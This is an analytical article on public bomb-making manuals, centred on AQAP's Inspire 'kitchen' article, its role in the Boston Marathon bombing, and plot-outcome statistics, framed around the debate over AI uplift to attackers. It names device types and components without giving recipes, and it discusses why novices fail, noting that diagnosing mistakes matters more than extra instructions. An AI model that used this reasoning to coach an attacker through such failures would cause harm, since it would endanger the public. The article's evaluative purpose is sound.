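# Attacks using public bomb-making manuals: the Inspire article, the Boston Marathon bombing and what AI adds

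## What was the Inspire article, and what was new about it?

In July 2010 al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the Yemen-based branch of al-Qaeda, published the first issue of Inspire, an English-language online magazine. It included an eight-page article called "Make a Bomb in the Kitchen of Your Mom", bylined "The AQ Chef", which aimed to teach complete beginners to build a pressure-cooker bomb at home. The article is known mostly because the perpetrators of the April 2013 Boston Marathon bombing reportedly learned from it.

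The Inspire article has since become a stock example in arguments about whether AI could help terrorists. Some people take it to show that dangerous instructions are already easy to find online, so a chatbot adds little. Others reply that people who try to follow such instructions usually fail, so a better teacher could add a lot. Both sides are arguing about public manuals, which are instructions for an attack that anyone can obtain without contact with a violent group. The article is a useful starting point because almost nothing in it was secret.

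### The magazine and its makers

Two American citizens shaped Inspire. Anwar al-Awlaki was a US-born cleric known for fiery sermons in English. Samir Khan, the editor, had started out on jihadist web forums and his own blog while living in the United States. Lemieux, Brachman and colleagues (2014), in *Inspire Magazine*, trace the publication to an earlier magazine, Jihad Recollections, which Khan put out in four issues during 2009. It offered long political commentary and biographies of al-Qaeda leaders to fairly educated readers. Forum users liked it but wanted more on how to take part in terrorism. One asked how he could help the fighters when he could not leave his elderly parents. Khan then moved to Yemen, joined AQAP, and created Inspire under al-Awlaki's supervision for a less bookish audience, whom it urged to act.

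The tone was odd for al-Qaeda. Khan filled the pages with American slang and jokes, including a recurring mock advertisement that made fun of Barack Obama in one issue. Max Fisher argued in The Atlantic that the magazine was probably a hoax, and some users of jihadist forums suspected an intelligence agency of baiting them. British security officials believed that both the magazine and its bomb instructions were genuine.

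The article offered to bring "our military training right into your kitchen" and spare readers the difficulty of travelling to AQAP. *Exploring the Role of Instructional Material in AQAP's Inspire and ISIS' Rumiyah* (Reed and Ingram, 2017) draws on the terrorism researcher Petter Nesser, who distinguished two generations of jihadists in Europe. The older networks, whose members had trained in al-Qaeda's Afghan camps, carried out attacks until about 2003 or 2004. By then the camps were gone, and the next generation had weaker ties to al-Qaeda and had to learn some other way. The al-Qaeda strategist Abu Mus'ab al-Suri had already argued in the 1990s for attacks by individuals with no direct link to the organisation.

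The kitchen article appeared in "Open Source Jihad", Inspire's regular how-to section. Over the years the section also covered encrypted messaging, rifle handling, arson and driving vehicles into crowds. It usually filled only a few pages of an issue, and the rest was sermons, news and argument.

### Public manuals before Inspire

Manuals of this kind are at least 125 years older than the magazine. The anarchist Johann Most published The Science of Revolutionary Warfare in German in 1885, drawing mostly on sources that were already public. A year later, after a bomb killed police officers at a labour rally in Haymarket Square in Chicago, prosecutors used the book against the anarchists on trial. According to *The Wrong Hands* (Segal, 2015), a review of Ann Larabee's history of such manuals, prosecutors needed only to show that the book had been near the defendants. In the early 1900s Italian-American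 anarchists circulated a political manifesto that included a handbook with plain directions for amateurs. Its chemistry was in any encyclopedia or textbook of the time.

The most famous American example is The Anarchist Cookbook (1971), which William Powell wrote as a teenager. Anderson (2016), in *The History of Do-It-Yourself Weapons and Explosives Manuals in America*, says it played an important role in instructing the Weather Underground and other radical groups of the period. But many of the people in Larabee's history whom prosecutors caught with such manuals said they were too inept to make a weapon from them, as Segal notes, and many others had never meant to try.

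The US government studied the availability of bomb-making instructions in the 1990s. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone had posted directions for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching bomb-making for criminal ends. In April 1996 Congress ordered a study instead, which the US Department of Justice (1997) delivered a year later. A committee of the department's lawyers, with officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, searched for instructions as any member of the public might. A cursory search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications substantially devoted to the subject. The FBI's explosives unit had another 48 or so underground titles in its library, all easy to buy. A single website had more than 110 texts. The committee concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions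 could easily get them, and that military, farming and engineering handbooks were as useful as underground publications.

The committee had much less evidence on whether the manuals caused bombings. Investigators had recovered bomb-making literature in at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996. (The department said this literature came from the internet, which seems unlikely for the earliest cases.) The department treated possession as strong circumstantial evidence of use, which seems fair, but a bomber can use a manual without needing it. The FBI had also recorded an almost fourfold rise in bombing incidents from 1984 to 1994. Nobody had tried to relate that rise to the spread of manuals, and the department admitted it had no data on what share of the rise, "if any", the manuals explained. It still expected them to play a significant role in future attacks.

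The technique in the Inspire article was not new either. In a 2004 memo, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that Afghan training camps commonly taught recruits to turn pressure cookers into bombs, as Voice of America reported after the Boston attack. The method was also routine in Pakistan, where the head of one province's bomb disposal squad said that about half of the more than 5,000 devices defused there since 2009 had used pressure cookers.

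### What AQAP changed

Lemieux and colleagues argue that the article's presentation was new. Anyone could already find the grievances and the weapon instructions separately, they write, but Inspire was potent because it packaged them together in a modern format and in colloquial American English. J.M. Berger, who has written a book on American jihadists, told Azmat Khan (2013), in *The Magazine that “Inspired” the Boston Bombers*, that the magazine's "most meaningful innovation" was to combine incitement with instructions.

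That is true of jihadist propaganda in English, but much less so of manuals in general. Italian-American anarchists had combined bomb-making instructions with a manifesto a century earlier. Reed and Ingram point out that the Irish Volunteers' magazine had how-to sections by the 1920s. They also cite The Turner Diaries, a 1978 white supremacist novel that puts practical guidance in a story justifying violence and that influenced the Oklahoma City bomber. AQAP's editors borrowed a format that had already worked and aimed it at young Muslims in Britain and America who had internet access but couldn't get to a training camp.

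The most careful description of the instructions in jihadist magazines comes from Conway, Parker and Looney, in *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*. They went through 26 issues of three English-language magazines, picked out every set of instructions, sorted the sets by type, and checked whether each picture showed the reader what to do or was only decoration.

| Magazine | Issues examined | Instructional guides | Guides on bombs |
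|---|---|---|---|
| Inspire (AQAP, 2010–2016) | 15 | 34 | 12 |
| Jihad Recollections (2009) | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Gaidi M'taani (al-Shabab, Somalia, 2012–2015) | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 43 | 13 |

Inspire thus accounts for nearly four in five of the guides and all but one of the bomb guides. Khan had also started Jihad Recollections, which in 2009 gave readers fitness routines and technology tips, most of it legal. Inspire, by contrast, carried a bomb guide in its first issue. Bombs were the most common subject of instruction across the fifteen issues examined, and bomb guides appeared more often in the later issues.

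The bomb guides were also the most heavily illustrated, averaging just under 32 instructional pictures each, compared with about 10 for the gun guides. They assumed no knowledge, played down the difficulty and stressed how ordinary the materials were. Most of the guides were about two and a half pages long, so the eight-page kitchen article was one of the longer ones. A December 2014 guide ran to 15 pages and divided the work into 17 stages, which Conway and colleagues read as an attempt to make the instructions easier to follow.

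They also argue that so many pictures must have raised a reader's chance of success. This is plausible, and at least one American intelligence official worried about the same thing, but we can't tell from the number of pictures how many readers managed to build anything. A clear diagram may help a beginner understand a step but not help him notice that he has done it badly.

Reed and Ingram think the attention to instructions is entirely misplaced. In their view, the how-to pages are of little value to AQAP unless the rest of the magazine has first persuaded the reader of its worldview. They cite an Inspire editor who mocked Western governments for fixating on the section, and they argue that AQAP would have given it far more space if it mattered most. The argument about space is weak because a usable recipe needs only a few pages, and the editor's taunts are propaganda too. Their main point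 is stronger. Bomb instructions had been available in libraries for decades, and very few of the people who could have read them wanted to hurt anyone. A magazine that supplied a motive along with the method could produce attackers whom a chemistry textbook would not, even if both taught the method equally well.

### Attempts to suppress the magazine

Governments began trying to stop Inspire with its first issue. British spies, apparently from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the bomb article with a cupcake recipe at the magazine's launch in 2010, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Britain used cupcake recipes to ruin al-Qaeda website* (2011). The operation is often dated to 2011, when it became public. Newsday's *Spy hackers turn bombs into cupcakes* reports that an unnamed British official confirmed to reporters that the attack had succeeded. The head of US Cyber Command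 had also considered the magazine a legitimate target, but the CIA objected that an attack would expose sources and methods. The CIA won the argument and then declined to act.

*British Intelligence Vandalizing Extremist Online Magazines* (Mikko, 2011), a post for the security company F-Secure, compares the genuine first issue of Inspire with the version doctored by British intelligence. The cover and table of contents looked identical, but from page 4 onwards the original text had been replaced with the raw code of a file of cupcake recipes, which looked like random characters and was unreadable as recipes. According to F-Secure, most jihadists who downloaded the first issue got this copy. AQAP reissued the magazine about two weeks later.

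In September 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen killed both al-Awlaki and Khan. The magazine kept coming out, but irregularly and somewhat less polished. The next known sabotage followed the Boston bombing. The Japan Times' *U.S. quietly sabotages al-Qaida's flashy online magazine* (2013) reports that American intelligence operatives corrupted a new issue, which appeared on 14 May 2013 with a garbled second page and twenty blank pages after it. It vanished from its host forum within half an hour. AQAP released a working issue 11 on 30 May, a delay of sixteen days, and celebrated the Boston attack in it as proof of the magazine's message.

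British courts have also convicted several people simply for possessing Inspire, and Australia has brought similar charges. American law is narrower. After the 1997 study, Congress made it a crime to teach or distribute bomb-making information. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that this applies only if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The law covers AQAP's editors in principle, though not in practice while they were in Yemen, and it does not cover a reader who merely downloads the file.

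None of this removed the article. In 2014 Lemieux and colleagues reported that all eleven issues of Inspire published up to then were widely available online. Earlier magazines had already imitated Inspire when, in February 2022, al-Qaeda-affiliated media released a new English-language magazine that *‘Mujahideen in the West’* (Carlos Q, 2022) describes as starkly reminiscent of it.

The article is therefore part of the baseline, which in debates about AI misuse means what a person could achieve without AI, using sources such as manuals and web search. Marginal uplift is how much a new tool increases a person's chance of success, or the harm done, over that baseline. Any uplift the article itself gave its readers over the older manuals must have come from how AQAP explained the technique and to whom, because the technique was already in circulation in 2010.

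## Did the article make the Boston Marathon bombing possible?

On 15 April 2013 two brothers, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, left pressure-cooker bombs in backpacks among the spectators near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. The bombs went off seconds apart. They killed Krystle Campbell, who was 29, Lingzi Lu, 23, and Martin Richard, 8, and injured about 260 other people, many of whom lost limbs. Three days later the brothers shot dead a campus police officer, Sean Collier, hijacked a car, and threw more bombs at the police who caught up with them in the suburb of Watertown. Tamerlan, 26, died after Dzhokhar ran him over while escaping. Police found Dzhokhar, 19, in a boat in a nearby backyard the next day.

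A jury convicted Dzhokhar on all 30 counts in 2015 and recommended the death penalty. An appeals court overturned the death sentence in 2020, and the Supreme Court restored it in *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022). His lawyers had admitted his part in the attack at the start of the trial, so nobody had to prove how the brothers learned to make bombs. They contested only the sentence, arguing that Tamerlan had led him into the attack.

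Two weeks after the attack, J.M. Berger told Khan that AQAP had "never had a successful attack attributable to Inspire, and now they do". "Attributable" could mean any of four things:

1. The brothers had the article.
2. They followed it when they built the bombs.
3. They could not have built the bombs without it.
4. It led them to attack.

### Did the brothers have the article?

The Tsarnaev brothers had the article. The Inspectors General of the CIA and other agencies (2014), who reviewed how the government had handled warnings about Tamerlan, report that the FBI found at least seven issues of Inspire on a computer he used, including the one with the bomb-making article. An FBI agent testified that the same issue was on Dzhokhar's laptop and that the article was on several devices, according to WBUR's *Key Moments From Day 10 Of Tsarnaev Trial* (2015).

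The indictment alleged that Dzhokhar had downloaded the article, but the defence said nobody could tell who had downloaded much of the radical material, the Press Herald reported. The prosecution's own terrorism expert told the jury he did not know either, according to NDTV (2015).

The defence's computer records suggest that Tamerlan copied Inspire to the laptop that became Dzhokhar's. *Tamerlan Tsarnaev Moved Inspire onto Dzhokhar's Computer* (2015), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, traces a file named "CompleteInspire" that appeared on another laptop on 21 December 2011. Early on 21 January 2012, the day Tamerlan flew to Russia, someone apparently used a thumb drive to copy it to the laptop Dzhokhar came to own. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors replied to evidence of this kind by saying it mattered little which computer held what, because Dzhokhar had logged into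 his email on his brother's machine.

This dispute was serious for jurors deciding whether to sentence the younger brother to death, but it matters much less for the article's role, since the brothers carried out the attack together. Between them they had the magazine for almost sixteen months beforehand, and perhaps longer. The first laptop had only been set up on the day the file appeared, so Tamerlan could have read Inspire earlier on another machine.

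### Did they follow it?

Dzhokhar Tsarnaev told FBI agents that he and his brother had built the bombs from instructions in Inspire, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

The agents obtained his statements in bad conditions. They questioned him in hospital, on and off, for more than 13 hours over a day and a half, according to the First Circuit's *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2020). He had several gunshot wounds, was on narcotic painkillers, and had his jaw wired shut. He asked repeatedly for a lawyer and did not get one. The government maintained that he was alert and lucid throughout, but told the court it did not intend to use the statements in its main case. The remark about Inspire is therefore known mainly from press reports. He would also have had a reason to credit the magazine if he was protecting an accomplice.

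The physical evidence is better. The FBI's explosives laboratory, the Terrorist Explosive Device Analytical Center, compared the bombs with the magazine. NBC News obtained the laboratory's analysis, and the Washington Examiner quotes a summary. Both the pressure-cooker bombs and the pipe bombs thrown in Watertown resembled designs in Inspire's first issue and shared several components with them, but the pressure-cooker bombs had different triggers and power sources.

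Coincidence is a poor explanation for the resemblance between the bombs and Inspire's designs, even if we ignore Dzhokhar's statement. Two kinds of bomb resembled designs in a single issue of the magazine, and the bombers had that issue on their computers. The pressure-cooker technique was older than Inspire, so they could in principle have learned it elsewhere, but it was rare in America. In GBH's *As the Death Sentence Is Imposed, a Question Lingers* (2015), Adam Hall, a chemist who had worked as a forensic expert for the Massachusetts State Police, said that federal investigators seldom saw pressure-cooker bombs on US soil.

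The differences between the bombs and the magazine's instructions also matter. At the trial, an FBI explosives expert, Edward Knapp, explained the instructions to the jury. Another emptywheel post describes the cross-examination, in which Knapp said he did not think Inspire mentioned one of the components the brothers had used. A defence lawyer then asked whether he knew that Tamerlan had searched the internet for information about that component, and the judge sustained an objection. The judge had earlier excluded evidence of Russian bomb-making material on Tamerlan's hard drive.

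The blog's author suspects that Tamerlan was working at least partly from a Russian design. But the exhibits also showed a Russian version of Inspire, so some of the Russian material may have been the same magazine in translation, which weakens this guess. Still, the brothers must have got the triggers from somewhere other than the article, whether that was another document, their own tinkering or another person. GBH reported that an FBI specialist could not tell the jury where part of the triggering system came from or how it was made.

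So the brothers very probably took the basic design from Inspire, but they did not get a complete working bomb from it.

### Could they have managed without it?

The claim that the article made the bombing possible could be wrong if the brothers had equally good instructions from elsewhere, or if they had help from someone who already knew how to build bombs. People who doubt that a manual was enough usually stress the possibility of help, and they can quote federal prosecutors in support.

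In May 2014 the prosecutors wrote that the bombs would have been "difficult for the Tsarnaevs to fabricate successfully without training or assistance". They added that searches of the brothers' homes and three vehicles had found virtually no explosive residue, although building the bombs should have left traces wherever it was done. They said this strongly suggested that other people had built the bombs or helped to build them.

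These passages come from the *Government's Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Suppress Statements* (2014), in which prosecutors defended the hospital interrogation, and they should be read with that purpose in mind. American law lets police question a suspect without the usual warnings when the public may be in danger, so the government needed to show that in April 2013 the FBI had good reason to fear accomplices and further bombs. The prosecutors listed the facts known to investigators at the time of the interview, including reports of suspicious objects around Boston, none of which turned out to be bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *Tsarnaevs may have had help in Boston Marathon attack, prosecutors say* (2014) pointed out that prosecutors did not say whether they still believed the brothers had had help.

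The filing is decent evidence that professional bomb investigators thought the bombs looked too good to be the work of two beginners, but it is not a finding that anyone helped them. According to the filing, Dzhokhar "steadfastly denied" that anyone else was involved.

Masha Gessen, who wrote a book about the brothers, told GBH that an FBI agent had testified at the trial that the bureau still did not know where they had made the bombs. Gessen called this "mind-boggling". Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts wondered whether others had taken part, given the number of bombs and how quickly the brothers had apparently made them.

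But the missing residue is mainly evidence that the bombs were built somewhere that has not been identified. Crockford herself suggested that somebody might have let Tamerlan use a garage without knowing why. Such a person would matter to the police but not to this question, because lending a garage does not provide bomb-making skill. Only help from someone with relevant skill would show that the written instructions were not enough, and the authorities have not publicly identified such a helper.

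The obvious place to look for such a person is Dagestan, a Russian republic with an Islamist insurgency. Tamerlan spent time there during a trip from January to July 2012. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Boston* (2014) gives conflicting accounts of what he did there. Journalists who had worked in Dagestan told visiting members of Congress that Tamerlan had met a known insurgent recruiter and tried to join the fighters, who turned him away partly because he seemed so Western. American officials in Moscow said investigators had found no evidence of a relationship with the recruiter and thought he had probably not tried to join. The committee's staff concluded that the known facts did not connect the attack to a foreign terrorist network but did raise "significant questions".

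Neither account describes any bomb training. If the journalists were right, the people best placed to train him had rejected him. Still, the committee's published report has passages blacked out, and the six months are only partly explained.

But the Boston police commissioner, William Evans, told GBH he was satisfied that the two brothers had carried out the attack alone. Hall thought one or both of them could have built the bombs without help, though he too wanted to know where they had made and tested them. According to Texas Public Radio's *Clues Suggest Boston Suspects Took A Do-It-Yourself Approach*, law enforcement and intelligence officials broadly agreed in April 2013 that the brothers could easily have carried out the attack without outside help. The officials formed that impression before the full details of the bombs were public, so it should carry less weight than Hall's opinion.

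The bombs also had a mixed record, as one might expect from amateurs. Both marathon bombs worked. Prosecutors counted four more in Watertown, and the First Circuit says that only "a couple" of those exploded. This is weak evidence, because the brothers were throwing the Watertown bombs in the middle of a gunfight.

Two men without known training most likely built the bombs themselves, using Inspire and at least one other source. It is unclear whether they tested anything first. This matters because tests would have given them some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing or by being taught and that written instructions convey poorly. If they did test, they succeeded by combining a manual with practice.

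Even so, Tamerlan could probably have carried out the bombing without the Inspire article. Knapp told the jury that "many sites" gave step-by-step bomb instructions, according to The Irish Times' *Boston bombing jury told brothers used al-Qaeda instructions*. Michael Bouchard, a former assistant director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, put the number of such websites in the hundreds. Tamerlan already had other bomb-making material on his own drive, and he found what he needed for the parts that Inspire did not cover.

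It is more plausible that the article helped the brothers than that it made the bombing possible. It was written for beginners and may have saved them time or mistakes, but nobody has evidence of how much.

### Did it lead them to attack?

AQAP was happy for people to think the article had made the bombing possible. *Al Qaeda Mag Praises 'Great' Tsarnaev Brothers for Boston Marathon Bombing* (Ross and Ferran, 2013) reports that the issue of Inspire that followed the attack gave a significant part of its 30-odd pages to the bombing and called the Tsarnaevs "two great brothers". The editors taunted that governments could stop attacks by individuals only by outlawing ordinary household goods, an apparent allusion to the kitchen article.

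AQAP's editors also wanted credit for more than the bomb-making instructions, since they celebrated the bombing as proof of the magazine's whole message. All of this is self-serving, because AQAP had not directed the attack and gained a great deal by presenting itself as the cause.

Tamerlan's history makes it unlikely that Inspire radicalised him. A former girlfriend told the FBI that he had shifted towards radical Islam between 2006 and 2009, before the magazine existed. In March 2011 Russia's security service warned the FBI that he was a follower of radical Islam and was preparing to join underground groups in Dagestan and Chechnya. It added that he had once hoped to wage jihad in the Palestinian territories but had given up because he spoke no Arabic. The earliest traced copy of Inspire dates from nine months after that warning.

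The magazine could still have affected what he decided to do. In 2011 he apparently wanted to fight abroad. He went to Russia in 2012 and, as far as investigators could establish, came back without joining anyone. In August, the month after his return, someone loaded a second copy of Inspire onto the laptop. By December, according to the Supreme Court, the brothers were studying an al-Qaeda guide to bomb-making. They attacked four months later. Inspire urged would-be fighters to attack at home and may have persuaded him to do so, but he may also have decided on an attack for other reasons and then gone back to a file he already owned.

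Tamerlan had plenty of other encouragement. His computers held many jihadist articles and videos, including material by or associated with al-Awlaki, and he posted jihadist videos on YouTube. Tamerlan may have been the most important influence on Dzhokhar, as Dzhokhar's lawyers argued. Dzhokhar wrote inside the boat that he acted because the US government was killing innocent Muslims. That was a standard theme of al-Qaeda propaganda, and he could have picked it up from Inspire, a sermon or his brother.

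The bomb instructions are the part of the magazine least likely to have motivated the brothers. They apparently had the instructions for about a year before they began to study bomb-making seriously.

There is no serious doubt that the brothers had the article, and they very likely followed it for the basic design. They probably did not need it. Inspire as a whole may have helped turn Tamerlan towards an attack in the United States, but the evidence is only circumstantial, and there is almost no evidence that the article did so by itself.

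## How often did public manuals suffice for an attack?

At least one bomber probably needed no instructions beyond public manuals, but most of the known plots linked to them ended in arrests before anything exploded. Those plots were foiled, meaning that the authorities or others stopped them before the plotters could act. A failed plot is one that breaks down through the plotters' own errors, such as building a device that does not work. The table covers six cases other than Boston.

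| Plot | Public manual | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Copeland, London, 1999 | Two manuals from the internet | Three bombs exploded, killing 3 people and wounding 139 | The bombs worked, and police caught him only after the third |
| Naser Abdo, Texas, 2011 | Inspire's kitchen article | Foiled | Arrest, with bomb components in his possession |
| José Pimentel, New York, 2011 | Inspire, according to AQAP | Foiled | Arrest before any attack |
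| Qazi brothers, Florida, 2012 | Inspire's first issue, allegedly | Foiled | Arrest while still plotting |
| San Bernardino, California, 2015 | Inspire, according to the US Justice Department | 14 people killed | The attackers used guns |
| Ahmad Khan Rahimi, New York and New Jersey, 2016 | Possibly Inspire | Two bombs exploded, injuring 29 people; others did not | Mixed: some devices worked, and one had been tampered with |

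The evidence linking attackers to manuals varies a lot in quality. It is good for Copeland, a neo-Nazi who bombed three parts of London in April 1999. According to The Independent's *Bomb-making advice easily available on the Internet*, he had downloaded two manuals at an internet café and taken them home to study. Police found printouts of a manual in his rented room. He told them he had acted alone, according to the appeal judgment, *R. v Copeland*. A campaigner against internet censorship told The Independent that Copeland had learned nothing he could not have found in a school chemistry book or a library. If so, the manuals may have been enough for his attacks without being necessary.

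Among the Inspire cases, the link to the magazine is firmest for Abdo, a former US soldier who was planning to attack a restaurant popular with soldiers. Conway and colleagues note that he had the kitchen article together with bomb components. *Practical Weaponry Inspired by Foreign Terrorist Organizations* (Reaves, 2016), written for the Anti-Defamation League, includes in its list of plots an allegation that the Qazi brothers meant to build a bomb from the directions in Inspire's first issue. A writer in Inspire later boasted that Pimentel had followed the magazine's instructions, but this writer is an unreliable source who got Pimentel's surname wrong.

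Rahimi allegedly left two pressure-cooker bombs in Manhattan, one of which exploded, and a pipe bomb that went off in New Jersey without hurting anyone. Both types of device appear in Inspire's first issue. But Reaves, writing within days of the attack, shows only that the types match, which is much weaker evidence that he used the magazine than the detailed comparison the FBI's laboratory made for Boston.

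The San Bernardino attackers killed with guns, so their attack is not evidence that bomb instructions work. Copeland is therefore the only case in the table with both a well-documented manual and bombs that killed people.

### Counting plots

We can't calculate a success rate from six cases that people remember because of their link to a manual. Several researchers and one intelligence service have tried to count more systematically, but none measured exactly how often a public manual was enough for an attack.

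The best evidence that Inspire's instructions helped anyone comes from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. MI5 told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2014), which was investigating the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby, that people involved in at least seven of the ten attacks planned in the UK since Inspire's first issue had read the magazine. MI5 judged that Inspire had "significantly enhanced the capability" of individuals in four of the ten. The evidence dates from August 2013, so it covers only about three years.

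The figure of four matters more than the figure of seven, because anyone planning a jihadist attack in Britain in those years was quite likely to come across the best-known English-language jihadist magazine, whether or not its instructions were any good. MI5 had access to surveillance and seized devices, so its judgment about capability deserves some weight. But the published report does not explain how MI5 reached that judgment, and greater capability does not necessarily mean a working bomb. Inspire was also one item among thousands, and the committee noted that it was not among the 20 files that London's police most often found in seized terrorist material. That doesn't contradict MI5, because the police database was not limited to people planning attacks.

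An arrest can leave it unclear whether a manual would have sufficed, as one British plot shows. In December 2010 the authorities monitored a plotter discussing how to build a pipe bomb from a recipe in Inspire's first issue. Four days later other members of the group were experimenting with the recipe, and the police arrested them all the next day. The group had plainly gone beyond possessing the recipe to using it. The police could not responsibly have waited longer, so nobody knows whether the group would have ended up with a bomb.

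In *From Inspire to Rumiyah*, Zekulin listed the tactics recommended in Inspire and in Islamic State's magazine Rumiyah, then looked for the first appearance of each in a dataset of 166 jihadist-inspired homegrown plots and attacks in 14 Western democracies. Some tactics appeared after publication, but often only after a considerable time. He concluded that the instructions had not resonated with readers "in real time".

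This is decent evidence against a new article setting off a wave of imitators, but much weaker evidence that the articles were useless. A file stays available for years, and the Boston bombers had Inspire for well over a year before they attacked. The comparison also covers only tactics, and a plotter might use a published tactic without having read the magazine, or read it carefully and then attack in some other way.

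### How the plots ended

The larger American datasets record how plots ended but not whether the plotters used a manual. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017 with weapons of every kind. Only 15 succeeded completely, and another ten succeeded in part. The authorities, the public or the plotters' families wholly or partly foiled 82% of the plots. Only 16 involved a failure by the plotters themselves, including changes of mind and mechanical mistakes.

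Most of these plots never tested anyone's skill, so "15 out of 121" does not show that do-it-yourself terrorism rarely works. Of the 114 plots for which START could establish the stages, 44 had got no further than talking about an attack or trying to acquire the means. Another 12 were known to the authorities from the start and ran up to the final act, mostly because undercover officers had supplied inert weapons and waited for the plotter to use them. A plotter who tries to set off a fake bomb built by the FBI has shown that he is willing to kill, but not that he could have built a real one.

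*Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025) comes closer to answering the question because it covers only bombs. Benda and Doctor searched press releases from all 94 federal court districts, then court records, for cases from 2009 to 2024 in which prosecutors charged a named person over a credible plan to bomb a target in the United States for an ideological cause. Of the 110 plans they found, the authorities foiled 80%, about 11% succeeded, and about 9% failed for technical or operational reasons.

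The last two figures imply that about 22 plots were not stopped, and that slightly more than half of those succeeded. That is a much higher success rate than the 11% figure suggests.

The one-half figure should not be applied to the foiled plots, though. Careless people are probably both easier to catch and worse at building bombs, so the plots that escaped the police may have had more capable people behind them. The numbers are also small, and the dataset includes every ideology and every source of knowledge, from military service to a magazine. Some successful attacks may be missing, because an attacker who dies in the attack will usually not face charges. Benda and Doctor describe the data as a conservative estimate of the threat.

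Some evidence suggests that jihadists in America fail more often with bombs than with other weapons. *American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) compared deadly attacks with unsuccessful plots between 1990 and 2014. Plotters chose bombs in 67% of the unsuccessful plots. Excluding the 2002 Beltway sniper shootings, which would have distorted the comparison, killers used bombs in only 8% of the deadly attacks, and most used guns. START also found more bombings among the foiled plots and more armed assaults among the successful ones.

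One explanation is that bombs are hard to make and guns in America are easy to buy. Gruenewald and colleagues suggest that unsuccessful plotters may lack the knowledge and skill to carry out the attacks they want. But they also found that informants were involved in over 64% of the unsuccessful plots and undercover agents in 42%. Some of these plotters may have settled on a bomb because an informant offered one. Building a bomb also takes time and requires buying materials, which gives the police more chances to notice. These factors could produce the same gap between bombs and guns even if the manuals were excellent.

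START's figures on people who acted alone also suggest that detection matters a great deal. True "lone wolves", with no outside guidance or face-to-face contact with fellow believers, accounted for 14% of plots. Yet 63% of the definite and possible lone wolves had some success. The lack of a teacher should have been a handicap, but they also had no associates who might inform on them. Many may have chosen easier weapons, so the 63% figure is not a success rate for manuals either.

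### Why manuals fail their readers

The statistics show little about what happens when someone tries to follow a manual. *A critical analysis of the role of the internet in the preparation* gives the most detailed account, which Holbrook reconstructed from prosecution documents in the case of two British men who planned to attack Jewish targets. Both men, whom he does not name, went to prison.

The men began watching synagogues and Jewish community centres about four months before their arrest. About three weeks before the arrest, they started trying to make an explosive, apparently without success. They then looked for more help and downloaded an enormous collection of bomb-making publications at once, with material from terrorist groups, academics, companies and government agencies. Some of it was written for police officers learning to recognise bombs. In the last few days, they also got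 an issue of Inspire through a contact on Facebook and opened it many times. Some of the items police later found matched the kitchen article in the magazine's first issue.

Even with all this, they were typing very basic questions into a search engine, such as how to make one ingredient and where to buy it. The results led them to websites and videos by amateur science enthusiasts with no connection to terrorism. When police came to the address on an unrelated matter, the residue of the attempted explosive was more than three weeks old and the men were still researching and experimenting.

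More instructions might not have helped these two men. They already had far more than they could read, including several versions of what they needed, but they seem to have lacked a way to pick the right one and work out what had gone wrong. A manual describes the result the reader should get, but if he gets a different one, he has to diagnose the problem himself, and a beginner often doesn't know which of his many small choices mattered. Holbrook's account gives no sign that the men had an experienced person to ask.

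Holbrook allows that they may instead have just been unwilling to work through so much material, and he thinks they lacked resolve as well as sophistication. Their record with simpler advice supports him. They had downloaded a guide to avoiding detection, bought a device for finding hidden microphones and tried to wipe their search history. But they left extremist documents on the desktop of a laptop with a jihadist flag as its wallpaper, and they forgot to clear the satellite navigation system that had logged their trips to synagogues. However, one of them did manage to stare at a fixed point and ignore every question in his police interviews, much as the guide recommended, which perhaps took nerve but required no practice in a workshop.

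Holbrook warns against generalising from a single case, but his account fits an older argument about tacit knowledge, which the terrorism researchers Michael Kenney and Anne Stenersen have made in different forms. As Conway and colleagues summarise it, the sceptics argue that bomb-making is a practical skill people can acquire reliably only through hands-on training, and that much of the written material is wrong. Kenney called online bomb-making guides "more aspirational than operational", and Stenersen compared the internet to a "pre-school of jihad" rather than a university.

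A manual's errors and a reader's inexperience compound each other. An experienced bomb-maker can spot and correct a bad recipe, but he needs a recipe least. A beginner whose first attempt fails can't tell whether the recipe or his technique was at fault, so he doesn't know whether to try again more carefully or discard the manual. Each attempt also costs him money and risks injury or discovery, so he can't keep trying until something works.

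People who think manuals matter point to the plots that worked. Copeland is the best example, since he had the manuals, said he had no help, and built three bombs that exploded within two weeks. The Boston brothers had no known training either, although they needed more than the one article. These cases show that written instructions can be enough, but the sceptics only need to show that they usually aren't, as Holbrook's case illustrates.

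The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. If one determined reader in ten could produce a working bomb, one side could cite a small but steady number of successful attacks, and the other could cite a much larger number of failures. The one in ten is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true figure.

### The people nobody counts

The true figure is hard to find mainly because nobody knows how many people tried. A reader who fails to build a bomb and gives up leaves no court record, and neither does one who builds something that would have worked but loses his nerve. Unrecorded failures make manuals look more effective than they are. Foiled plots have the opposite effect if some of the arrested plotters were close to succeeding. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger, though abandoned attempts seem likely to be more common than foiled plots, given how hard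 Holbrook's pair found the early steps.

Many more people must have merely read Inspire. MI5 told the Intelligence and Security Committee that reading it was not enough to justify intrusive surveillance, and that not everyone who looks at extremist material goes on to engage with violent extremism. The committee wanted a tougher line on people who engaged with such material, but did not dispute that many of them never act. The kitchen article's success rate among all its readers must be tiny. Even a flawless manual would have a tiny success rate, because most readers never wanted to bomb anyone.

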